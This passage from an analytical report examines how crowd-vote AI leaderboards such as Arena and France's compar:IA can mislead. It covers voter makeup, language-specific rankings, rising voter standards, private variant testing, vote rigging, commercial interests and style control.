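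On political questions, the voters' own opinions could matter more. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive votes on political or historical disputes in which one answer took a side and the other presented several views. The answer that took a side won 54% of these votes, which is compatible with an even split. But voters may have voted for answers that took their own side and against those that took the other. If so, the result would depend on the balance of political opinion among the voters, which nobody outside Arena can check.

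Researchers could separate the effects of taste and prompts by having two groups of people judge models' answers to each other's prompts. Prompts matter if the ranking changes with whose prompts are used, and taste matters if it changes with who judges. Arena's ordinary votes can't provide this test, because most visitors judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves.

Outsiders can correct for the mix of prompts because they can see the prompts and choose which ones to count. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets a company select and weight the topics it cares about and see how the ranking changes. But outsiders can't correct for taste in the same way without information about the voters.

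### One ranking for 116 languages

Moondra and colleagues argue that a single global ranking is misleading because it combines groups of voters who disagree. They analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. They fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to all the votes and 388 separate rankings to subsets of them, such as votes in German, on mathematics, or on creative writing in Portuguese.

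In rankings by language family, each of the top five models was on average between 5 and 14 places away from its global rank. Grok-4, third in the global ranking, came last among votes in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. Such differences may not reflect taste, because Arabic and English speakers with identical standards could still rank a model differently if it writes worse Arabic than English.

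Some of the differences are also noise, because many of the groups are small. Moondra and colleagues included any group with at least 50 votes, which is fewer than one vote per model. In their example from Italian creative writing, one vote put a Llama model above a GPT model, and another put OpenAI's o3 above an Amazon model. Nobody had compared either of the first two models with either of the other two, but the formula still ranked all four.

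Two of the paper's most striking figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The first is that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another vote on the same two models went the other way. Suppose one model in each pair wins 64 of 100 votes. The 36 votes for its rival cancel 36 of those 64, so 72 votes cancel in total. This would happen even without groups with conflicting tastes, if every voter had the same 64% chance of preferring the stronger model.

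The paper also reports that the top 50 models on Arena's site in May 2026 were within 50 points of each other. It converts that gap to a win rate of at most 53% and calls the models statistically indistinguishable. But a 50-point gap on Arena's scale is a 57% win rate, because the scale uses powers of 10 and the paper's conversion table uses powers of *e*. A small difference can also be real. A few hundred votes are enough to tell a 57% win rate from an even split, and top models receive many more.

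Moondra and colleagues propose a "portfolio" instead of a single ranking. It is a small set of rankings that together cover nearly all votes. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a chosen probability of winning, such as 65%. One way to build the set is to start with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly add the one that covers the most remaining votes until few are left. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold.

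The paper concludes that nearly all users fall into one of five "preference clusters". The figures don't establish this, because the method picks the best-fitting ranking after seeing each vote. A vote on an English prompt counts as covered if a ranking based on Thai votes happens to predict it. Any ranking with large gaps between the models, paired with the same ranking upside down, would cover every vote, whoever the voters were, because one of the two would always predict the winner with high probability.

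Moondra and colleagues scored their rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them. A fairer test would be to decide in advance which ranking applies to which votes, for example by language, then fit the rankings to some of the votes and measure how well they predict the rest. They found that random groups of votes separated the models less sharply than language groups did. This is some evidence that language matters, though the comparison is fair only between groups of similar size.

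They also propose small portfolios of models, which are more useful in practice because a company with customers in many countries doesn't have to pick one model for everybody. They estimate that six models chosen with one of their methods would satisfy about 39% of voters by a fairly strict standard, compared with 21% for the top six in the global ranking. These percentages depend on guesses about how each voter would have judged models they never saw. But the top six can easily include several versions of the same model with the same weaknesses, so it makes sense to choose a more varied set.

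### France's compar:IA

The French government runs its own voting site, compar:IA, which works much like Arena. It opened to the public in October 2024 and had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026, according to its operators (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). About 89% of the data was in French. Visitors don't need an account, and the operators don't ask for their age, job or education.

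Many of the visitors seem to be pupils or students. The operators say schools and universities use the site widely, and science, technology and education together account for 32% of prompts. PIX, a national platform for teaching and certifying digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course. The operators expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site through PIX in 2026. If one in ten of them voted once, they would add 150,000 votes.

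compar:IA published its first ranking in November 2025. Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French company Mistral AI, came first, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet was outside the top ten, according to *Popularity, Bias, and Sovereignty*, an article from aivancity, a French AI school that promotes its own rival rankings. The result surprised people who had followed other tests. Mistral Medium 3.1's predecessor had ranked 25th of 115 models on a combined index of test results when it came out in May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3*.

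The voting is blind, as on Arena, so voters don't see Mistral's name, but they might still recognise its style and favour it out of national loyalty. In a later release of the data, 19% of decisive French votes came from a mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves, which makes guessing easier. Ranking the models using only randomly chosen pairs would show whether this mode affects the ranking.

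At least four other explanations are possible, and different evidence would support each of them.

| Possible reason for Mistral's lead | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It writes better French than its rivals | It ranks much higher among Arena's French votes than among Arena's other votes |
| compar:IA's visitors ask questions that suit it | Its lead shrinks when each topic gets the same weight as on Arena |
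| Voters like its formatting | Its lead shrinks when voters see the same answers in plain text |
| compar:IA's voters have unusual tastes | A representative sample of French adults ranks it lower on the same prompts and answers |

Some evidence suggests that language is not the main reason the two sites differ. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compared compar:IA's ranking with Arena's. (Zilinskas works for compar:IA.) The rank correlation was 0.78 with Arena's French votes and 0.79 with all of Arena's votes, where 1 would mean an identical order. If language were the main reason, the French correlation should be higher. But the French comparison had fewer models, and neither figure shows where Mistral Medium stood.

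Formatting probably contributes, since the model fell from 2nd to 28th on the site's July 2026 leaderboard when the operators adjusted for formatting and length. Nobody has yet published the equivalent test for prompts, although the released data includes the topic of each conversation. A rough check on the pool of voters would be to compare votes cast in term time with those cast in school holidays. Recruiting a representative sample would be a better check.

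Other results from the site suggest that France has little to do with it. On the same leaderboard, before any adjustment, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 5th and the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 15th. Both come from Google, so something other than the developer must have made voters prefer the weaker model. It could be style or speed. Termignon and colleagues say voters may judge slow models more harshly. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.1* (2025) describes the model as having an improved tone and better performance, and a pleasant tone could win votes in any country.

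The pilots that compar:IA is starting in Lithuania, Sweden and Denmark will provide another test, with the same blind procedure but different voters and languages. If Mistral's models also lead there, neither the French language nor French voters can be the whole explanation. If they don't, we won't know whether language or voters made the difference, because the pilots change both at once.

### The operators' own caveats

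Termignon and colleagues describe their ranking as exploratory and educational rather than a formal benchmark. They have no demographic data, so they can't reweight the votes to match the French population or tell whether one group of users is behind a result. They believe their visitors are more interested in AI than most people, and that their outreach through schools adds to this bias.

They also doubt that the prompts are typical. The site may publish anything a visitor types, so people avoid confidential questions about their work. Some visitors write short prompts to test the models rather than to get something done. The publicity for compar:IA may also encourage more questions about French language and culture than people in France would normally ask a chatbot.

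Some of their caveats concern the models rather than the voters. For a time, the site ran freely downloadable models without standing instructions, while commercial models usually came with their own. Some companies that run models for the site may also have used compressed versions without saying so. A model can therefore lose votes for reasons unrelated to its quality or to who is voting.

The public data has no user identifier either. If a teacher asks 30 pupils to try the same prompt, their votes look like those of 30 unrelated visitors. If this happens often, the ranking's margins of error will be too narrow.

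### Turnover and drift

If PIX brings hundreds of thousands of teenagers to compar:IA, the ranking could change because different people are voting. This change in voters is called turnover, and its effect on the totals is called a composition effect. The ranking could also change because the same people start to judge differently, which is called drift.

A change in who votes can have the same effect on the totals as a change in how strictly people vote. Suppose hobbyists reject both answers 10% of the time and professionals 30% of the time. If 80% of voters are hobbyists and the rest are professionals, the overall rejection rate is 14%. If hobbyists fall to half of the voters, it rises to 20%, though nobody has become stricter. It would also rise to 20% if hobbyists remained 80% of voters and both groups became 6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers.

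To tell these apart, researchers have to follow individual voters while the models stay the same. If the models change, a rise in rejections might just mean that they got worse. Chen and colleagues found both conditions in Arena's older log.

They selected 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, in which neither model could change. Some were dated versions that companies promise to leave alone, such as gpt-4-0314, and the rest were models with published, fixed weights. The researchers then fitted a simple formula:

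chance of a "both are bad" vote = level for this pair of models + b × months since May 2023

Each pair has its own level, which accounts for how good the two models are, so b measures how fast the share of "both are bad" votes changed for the same pair. It was 1.71 percentage points a month, and the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

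The long-run pace was probably a little slower than 1.71 points a month. Most of the votes were on pairs that stayed on the site for only a couple of months. Among the few pairs with votes over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. A surge of visitors in the last week of the log also raised the overall figure, which is 1.56 without that week.

Meanwhile, the models on the site were improving quickly. A typical model from August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet "both are bad" hardly changed as a share of all votes, going from 19.4% to 20.6%. Voters' standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

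### Whether the voters really changed

Harder prompts could also have produced more rejections. The log contains no text, but it includes labels for each prompt's language, topic and difficulty. Accounting for these reduced the rise only to about 1.6 points a month. On easy English prompts with a single exchange, the rise was still 1.30 points a month. The labels are fairly crude, so visitors could have been asking harder questions in ways the labels miss. A small set of frequently repeated prompts would have been a better test, but it had too few votes to give a clear answer.

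Chen and colleagues also looked for changes in how companies ran the models and in the design of the voting page. Rejections rose by 1.16 points a month for models whose answers had stayed about the same length, which makes hidden changes to those models less likely. Arena's developers changed the page 56 times, and rejections still rose by 1.03 points a month in the periods between changes.

The researchers then compared voters, using network addresses to identify them.

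| Votes compared, always on the same pair of models | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 points |
| Votes from the same address over time | 1.90 points |
| Repeat votes from one address on one pair, over a month apart | 2.30 points |
| First votes from new addresses, by date of arrival | 1.25 points |

The second row is the main evidence of drift. It covers 24,508 addresses that voted over at least a month, which made up 6% of the addresses but cast 29% of the votes. Votes from the same address became harsher, which turnover alone would not produce. The third row is an even closer comparison, but it rests on only 11,642 votes and is much less precise.

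Newcomers who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers. They may have used better chatbots elsewhere and so expected more, or they may have been different kinds of people from earlier newcomers. If anything, the steady arrival of new voters probably slowed the overall rise, because in any given month, addresses with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers than addresses with fewer.

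This differs from Li and Hitt's explanation for falling book ratings, in which ordinary readers replaced fans. It also means that a company can't avoid the problem by keeping the same raters for years.

However, a network address does not reliably identify a voter. Everyone in a school or office may share one address, and one person may have separate addresses at home and on a phone. Internet providers also reassign addresses, so votes from the same address in March and June may come from different households. Some apparent drift could therefore come from different people voting from the same address, and some apparent newcomers could be regular voters with new addresses.

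This weakness could produce the same result. If addresses were unrelated to who was voting, votes from a single address would still become harsher at about the same rate as everyone else's. The evidence for drift therefore depends on most addresses belonging to the same person or household for at least a month or two. That seems likely for many of them, but we can't confirm it from the log. A panel of known people who judged the same saved answers every few months would show whether individual voters become harsher.

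We don't know why voters became harsher. They may have come to expect more or become better at spotting mistakes. Better chatbots are a plausible cause, but the models on Arena improved so steadily that we can't separate their effect from that of anything else that changed over the same months. Seeing a strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, so any effect of better chatbots builds up slowly.

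### Old models as a fixed reference

A company that tracks only its own product's ratings could easily mistake users' rising standards for a decline in the product. Chen and colleagues show how to avoid this by having users also rate some models that haven't changed. Suppose the share of users who reject a chatbot's answers rises from 15% to 25% in six months, while the share who reject the unchanged models' answers rises by 6 percentage points. Harsher judging then accounts for about 6 of the chatbot's 10 points, and only the other 4 may reflect a problem with the chatbot.

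The researchers tested this on 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they measured the monthly rise in rejections in votes that didn't involve it, and subtracted that from the model's own monthly rise. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting worse, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points a month, and only three models still showed a clear rise.

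The method works whether the cause is turnover, drift or harder prompts, as long as it affects all models about equally. But if a site attracts more people who like short answers, for example, concise models' scores will rise and wordy models' scores will fall, and subtracting the same number from both won't correct for that.

Companies also retire old models. Mistral AI, for example, set 22 May 2026 as the end date for Mistral Medium 3.1, nine months after its release. Saved answers to a fixed set of prompts would last longer, and would also rule out changes in the prompts. But a company should still keep the uncorrected figure, because if customers now expect more, it needs to know that they are less satisfied, even if its product is no worse.

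### How stable the ranking is

The rise in rejections had little effect on which model voters preferred. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no trend between January and August 2024. That share may have risen or fallen by up to 2 points over those months, while rejections rose by about 14 points. The share did fall in 2023, when there were far fewer votes and models, so the evidence of stability covers less than eight months. The share is also an average, so it could hide gains for some models and losses for others.

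More "both are bad" votes can still shrink the gaps between scores, depending on how analysts count them. Suppose one model wins 60% of decisive votes against another. If analysts drop the "both are bad" votes, it leads by 70 rating points. If they count each one as half a win for each model, as Chen and colleagues did in their own ratings, it still leads, but by 58 points when these votes make up 17% of the total and by 48 points when they make up 31%.

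The broad order of models also seems to stay similar when the voters change. Arena and compar:IA have different visitors, languages and prompts, yet their rankings had a correlation of 0.79 across the 49 models that Zilinskas and colleagues could match. Both sets of voters can clearly tell strong models from weak ones. But at that correlation, a model's two ranks still typically differ by about nine places.

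The exact order at the top is much less certain. In November 2026, only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on Arena. In the coding example above, reducing the share of coding prompts from 30% to 10% moved model A by 35 points relative to model B. A buyer choosing among the top fifteen would learn more from votes in its language and on its kind of task than from the overall ranks, provided there are enough of those votes.

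## How ranked companies and organised voters can move a leaderboard

Voters on Arena can choose only between the answers the site shows them. AI companies decide which models to enter and how many versions of each to try, and Arena decides how often to show each model and when to retire it. These decisions can change a model's rank even if the voters and their tastes stay the same.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined these decisions using about 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of its 13 authors work at Cohere and a ninth works at the Allen Institute for AI, and both organisations have models on Arena. The researchers began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than commercial rivals. They disclose all this. Arena also has an interest in defending its ranking, so neither side's account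 is sufficient on its own.

### Private tests

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. Visitors vote on these models as they would on any others, but the scores go privately to the developer. A company can test several versions at once, release the one that scored best and never publish the rest.

To find out who was doing this, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta's 27 were on the site in March, just before the company released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. They found no private models from university labs.

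The counts are approximate, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. The three months included the run-up to a big Meta launch, so companies with launches at other times may have tested just as heavily before theirs. Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its reply.

Arena did dispute the charge of favouritism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. Since January 2025 it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere, counting image models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That makes it hard to argue that Arena turned smaller companies away. But Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old one hadn't made this clear. Singh and colleagues say they learned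 of the practice only in conversations with Arena in November 2024. Even if the policy applied to everyone, companies that knew about it had an advantage, and nobody outside Arena can tell which companies knew.

### The best of 27

A company that tests many variants and releases the top scorer benefits partly from luck. Suppose it tests 27 variants that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,400, and that sampling noise typically moves each measured score by 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest of 27 such scores lands on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to have about 1,420 points. The expected gain is the noise multiplied by a number that depends on how many variants the company tried:

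| Variants tested | Expected lead of the highest score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The multiplier grows slowly, so going from 27 variants to 50 adds only two or three points here. For a model that wins about half its contests against opponents with well-established scores, the Bradley–Terry formula gives noise of roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. Noise of ten points therefore corresponds to about 1,200 votes. With 3,000 votes, the noise is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants should gain about 14 points.

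Arena simulated the same situation, using 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and got a gain of about 11 points, which looks about right. The gain fades once people vote on the released model. If Arena pools the 3,000 original votes with 3,000 new ones, an 11-point lead due to luck shrinks to between 5 and 6 points. After 27,000 new votes, it is about 1 point.

Singh and colleagues give much larger gains, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Both figures can't describe the same simulation, because more variants should bring a larger gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note linked to Arena's reply, objects that the researchers drew the scores from a bell curve whose width they chose, so the width determined the gain. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Sampling noise is far smaller than that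 after thousands of votes, so the variants would have to differ in how much voters really like them.

Variants often do differ in quality, and more votes won't remove these differences. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise is still 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22, and the winner will appear about 45 points better than the average variant. Around 9 of those points are luck, which new votes will erase. The other 36 are real and will last as long as the tastes of Arena's voters stay the same.

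Arena defends this on the grounds that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is fair if Arena's visitors want roughly what the company's customers want. But if the 36 points come from a tone that these visitors enjoy, the model will keep its higher rank even though people elsewhere gain nothing from the tone. A developer can't tell from the votes which is true, but could find out by asking people who don't use Arena to compare the winning variant with the rejected ones.

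Private testing also affects comparisons between companies. If one company enters the best of 27 variants and another enters the only one it tried, the first may rank higher even though its typical variant is worse. Someone choosing between the two products can reasonably ignore this, because they will use the released variants. It matters more to an investor or a journalist who uses the ranking to judge which company is better at building models.

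Cohere also tried the strategy on Arena itself. It entered the same small image model twice without telling Arena the entries were identical. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so the result was no evidence of a real difference. Arena is right, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because with margins that wide, two identical models will differ by about 12 points on average, and a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from luck, at least until new votes arrive.

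Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. The 38-point gap is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce at that sample size, so at least part of it is probably real. But one pair is weak evidence of how far a typical company's variants differ.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick, a new model from Meta, entered Arena's leaderboard in second place. Arena's visitors had voted on a version listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised to appeal to people. Meta published a different version for anyone to download.

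Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of the policy did not match what Arena expected (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers themselves, and said it would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. That version ranked around 32nd when it appeared a few days later.

The votes accurately reflected what visitors preferred, including the experimental version's chatty style. The mistake was to apply the result to a different model with nearly the same name. No change to the voters or the statistics would have prevented this, because even a perfectly representative sample would have been judging the wrong model.

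Arena has since tightened its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score before its model's full public release must confirm in writing that it intends to release the same model Arena tests. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. A company can still comply by releasing the version it tuned to please Arena's voters. The leaderboard would then label the model accurately, but customers would get the chatty version.

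Maverick's case combines the mismatch with heavy private testing. The most extreme example in the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* is a provider, not named there, that tested 27 private variants before one went public in second place. Without the other 26 scores, outsiders can't tell how much of that ranking came from choosing among the variants and how much came from customisation they may all have shared.

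### Who receives the prompts

A company that runs its own model for Arena also sees each prompt the site sends to it, so the more contests its models appear in, the more it learns about what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated how the contests were divided among companies.

| Developers | Estimated share of Arena's data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models, including those two | 61.4% |
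| 83 models with downloadable weights | 29.7% |
| 41 models that count as fully open-source | 8.9% |

Arena objected that the researchers had put open models' share of the data at 8.8% when the correct figure was 40.9%. Most of this gap comes from different definitions of "open". The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding downloadable ones, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, brings the researchers' total to 38.6%. On the broader definition, open models received around 40% of the data and proprietary models around 60%.

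Part of the imbalance arose because Arena showed some models far more than others. Singh and colleagues report that models from Google and OpenAI reached 34% of a day's contests, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. These peaks probably exaggerate the difference. If the researchers gathered their 5,800 contests evenly over three months, they had only about 65 a day, so each company's highest day partly reflects luck, as its highest-scoring variant does. But Arena agrees that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, because this makes the site more enjoyable for visitors.

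Appearing more often doesn't directly raise a model's score, because Arena's scoring accounts for how often each model appears. But more appearances do bring a company more prompts, as does private testing. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat some of them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies.

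To measure how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of a small Llama model. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

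| Training material from Arena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline claim of a 112% gain comes from the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena correctly objects that no human voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show what would happen on Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but that correlation comes from comparing models in general. It could be weaker among models that companies have trained on Arena's own prompts, if the training improves their ratings from the automated judge more than their ratings from people.

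Singh and colleagues also read the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the copies had learned to do well on Arena rather than improved in general. The scores are weak evidence for this, because practice on real conversations could make a model more helpful in most conversations, on Arena or elsewhere, without teaching it the facts that a multiple-choice exam tests. Entering the three copies on Arena and also showing their answers to people who never use it would resolve both arguments, but neither side has done this.

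### Models that disappear

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This affected about 88% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones. In its reply, Arena did not dispute the count and promised clearer labels. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* gives 15 June 2025 as the start of a public list of retired models.

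Retiring a model can distort scores as well as reduce its developer's data. A retired model keeps a score based on the prompts that visitors wrote while it was active, but the mix of prompts has since changed. Non-English prompts rose from 24% of the total in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that is strong in Russian but was retired in 2023 did not benefit from that rise.

The researchers illustrated this by simulating four models on two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Halfway through, most of the contests switched to the second task. Retiring one model at that point produced a different final ranking from keeping all four, because its old results still affected its opponents' scores. The simulated reversal is extreme, and the researchers did not measure how much retiring models has changed Arena's real ranking.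 The effect matters least to readers who compare only current models.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. A year later, Arena had adopted one of them in full.

| Recommendation in April 2025 | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Developers get results for unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model during testing |
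| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No cap except the site's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show most often the pairs whose results are most uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena also marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after the release. It originally planned to do this only for companies that had tested more than ten variants at once, and to require 2,000 new votes. The later rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are needed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy, has the same rules on private testing. Marking scores as preliminary deals reasonably well with luck, but it does nothing about variants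 that differ in how well they suit Arena's voters.

Arena could publish how many variants each company tried privately without publishing their scores. Readers would then know whether a new model in second place was the only one its developer tried or the best of 27. If Arena published the scores too, companies would probably test fewer unfinished models, and visitors would lose their early look at new models.

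Private tests may also take up much of the volunteers' effort. The policy guarantees that at least 20% of contests will be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Arena doesn't publish the actual share.

### When two votes change the winner

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and IBM looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. In one ranking, removing two votes out of more than 57,000 was enough, according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*. Testing every combination of votes would have taken far too long, so the researchers used an approximation to find the most influential ones, then checked the result by recalculating the ranking without them. In some of these influential votes, the visitor seemed to have chosen the clearly worse answer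 by mistake.

Removing two votes can change the winner only if the top two models are nearly tied. For a model with 2,000 votes, removing one win lowers its score by roughly a sixth of a point, while the usual margin of error is about 15 points either way, so a lead that depends on two votes is not evidence that one model is better. The researchers also chose the votes that would change the result most, and removing two at random would almost never change the winner. Arena publishes rank spreads to warn readers about such near ties, though news reports usually mention only who came first.

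Fragility of this kind is separate from bias. The Facebook survey's vaccination estimate was much too high, but it was extremely robust, since someone would have had to remove about 90,000 vaccinated people from a week's 250,000 respondents to bring it down to the correct figure. A ranking can be fragile without being biased if it draws on exactly the right people and two models happen to be equally popular with them.

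The same team found that the top model was harder to displace on a platform with expert raters and better prompts, where it took removing 83 of 2,575 judgements, or about 3%. This may be because the experts judged carefully, but a clear favourite would produce the same result even with careless raters. Either way, the test doesn't show that the experts picked the right model. The researchers suggest asking voters how confident they are, which could help a site discount arbitrary choices.

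### Rigged votes

Some people may vote to change the ranking rather than to say which answer they prefer. Blind voting only partly prevents this, because software can often identify a model from its answers, as researchers have shown.

The more honest votes a model already has, the more dishonest votes it takes to move its score. Suppose a new model has won half of 3,000 contests. Adding 300 false wins would raise its score by about 32 points, nearly the distance between fifteenth place and first on Arena in November 2026. The same 300 wins would add only about 2 points for a model with 43,000 votes, the average on that leaderboard. Dishonest voters also have to wait for the model they want to promote to come up, which happens rarely on a site with hundreds of models.

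Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, cite an earlier study which estimated that moving a model up one place would take more than 10,000 votes, or more than 20,000 near the top. Their own strategies needed only hundreds of votes to improve a model's rank. They tested these in a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes, to avoid contaminating the live ranking. They had told Arena about the danger in September 2024. Arena's text leaderboard now has more than five times as many votes, which should make established models harder to move, but a newly added model still starts with none.

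Arena's defences include tests to block bots, limits on votes from one network address, and checks for unusual voting patterns. Min and colleagues tried several countermeasures in their simulation and concluded that Arena needed stronger ones. However, a vote limit tight enough to stop a cheat could also exclude most of a class voting from one school address.

Outsiders can't tell how much rigging has taken place. Nobody knows how many rigged votes Arena has missed, and the published data don't show how many it caught because, as Singh and colleagues note, Arena removes suspicious votes before it publishes any data.

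### Who gains from a high rank

AI companies cite their rank when they launch models, so they have a reason to care about it. Arena now has a financial relationship with many of them. It became a company in April 2025, the month "The Leaderboard Illusion" appeared, and began selling evaluations that September. In mid-2026, Angelopoulos announced that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million.

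Arena's revenue comes from AI developers and other businesses, which buy detailed analyses of how its users respond to their models. Customers pay for what they use, so the revenue may not recur, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations, and all three have models in the ranking. Reuters reported a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026, and by October it was $3.1 billion, according to Forbes Greece's *Arena* (2026).

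Arena's paying customers can learn what its voters like and adjust their models accordingly. A company with a large budget could gain points this way without any favour from Arena, and the ranking would then partly reflect how much each company had spent on studying Arena's volunteer voters. There is no public evidence that a customer can buy a better rank from Arena, which would have a lot to lose by selling one, because its product is worth little if people stop trusting the leaderboard.

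Arena says that anyone can audit its leaderboard because it publishes its ranking code and a portion of its data. Singh and colleagues found that the published data leaves out contests involving private models, so outsiders can check the calculations but not the selection that came before them.

Gamblers also have a financial reason to influence the rankings. The betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi have offered markets on which company will have the top AI model on a given date, settled by Arena's text leaderboard. If the top two models are nearly tied on that date, moving one of them by a single point could be enough to win a bet.

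## Errors that a representative crowd would still make

Even if Arena blocked every rigged vote, banned private tests and replaced its volunteers with a random sample of the world's adults, some voters would still choose the confident, wrong answer about cake pans. A mistake like this is a shared error rather than a composition effect if it would remain when everyone in the target population voted under the same conditions.

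Researchers can't poll everyone, so they rely on indirect evidence that a representative crowd would make the same error. They can check whether very different crowds make the same mistake. They can also keep the crowd fixed and change the answers, for example by rewriting a correct answer in a hesitant tone. If the votes change, the voters' backgrounds can't be the reason. Voting conditions also matter, because someone with three minutes to read an answer will miss errors they would catch in an hour.

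### How style control works

Voters tend to prefer answers that are long and neatly laid out. Style control, which LMSYS introduced on Arena in 2024, tries to estimate how the models would rank if all their answers were equally long and formatted alike. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each feature. With bold text as the only feature, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g × d)))

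Here d is how much more bold text A's answer contains than B's, measured in standard deviations. The fit uses the votes to estimate a single g for all models. Each model has its own score, so the estimate of g depends mainly on how each model's results change when it uses more or less bold text than usual.

Zilinskas and colleagues applied this method to 137,293 decisive French votes from compar:IA, adding measures of length, readability and vocabulary. In the full analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 52.6%. More varied vocabulary, measured as the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch, was associated with 16.8% higher odds, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 53.9%.

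These effects are small for a single vote, but they can shift the rating of a model that always writes the same way. An 11% increase in odds is worth 18 points on a leaderboard's scale. A model whose answers usually had two standard deviations more bold text than its rivals' would lose about 36 points in the adjustment.

The figure for bold text depends on what else the analysis includes. It was 27.0% when bold was the only feature, 19.0% when other formatting was included, and 11.0% once length and language were included. Long answers tend to contain more bold text and more lists, so it's impossible to tell from the votes exactly which of these voters were responding to.

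The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. Mistral Small fell 35 places and Mistral Large 33, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose 43. Mistral Medium 3.1 dropped from 2nd to 28th on the site's live leaderboard, but only to 15th when the researchers adjusted their own data for formatting alone. A model's "style-controlled" rank therefore depends on both the votes and the features the analyst controls for.

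### Whether formatting is a bias or a help

If style control only removed a superficial bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of what models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven such tests and found no improvement in agreement. The table gives the rank correlations for the three tests of most interest: a broad index of many tests, a set of difficult science questions, and a set of advanced mathematics problems.

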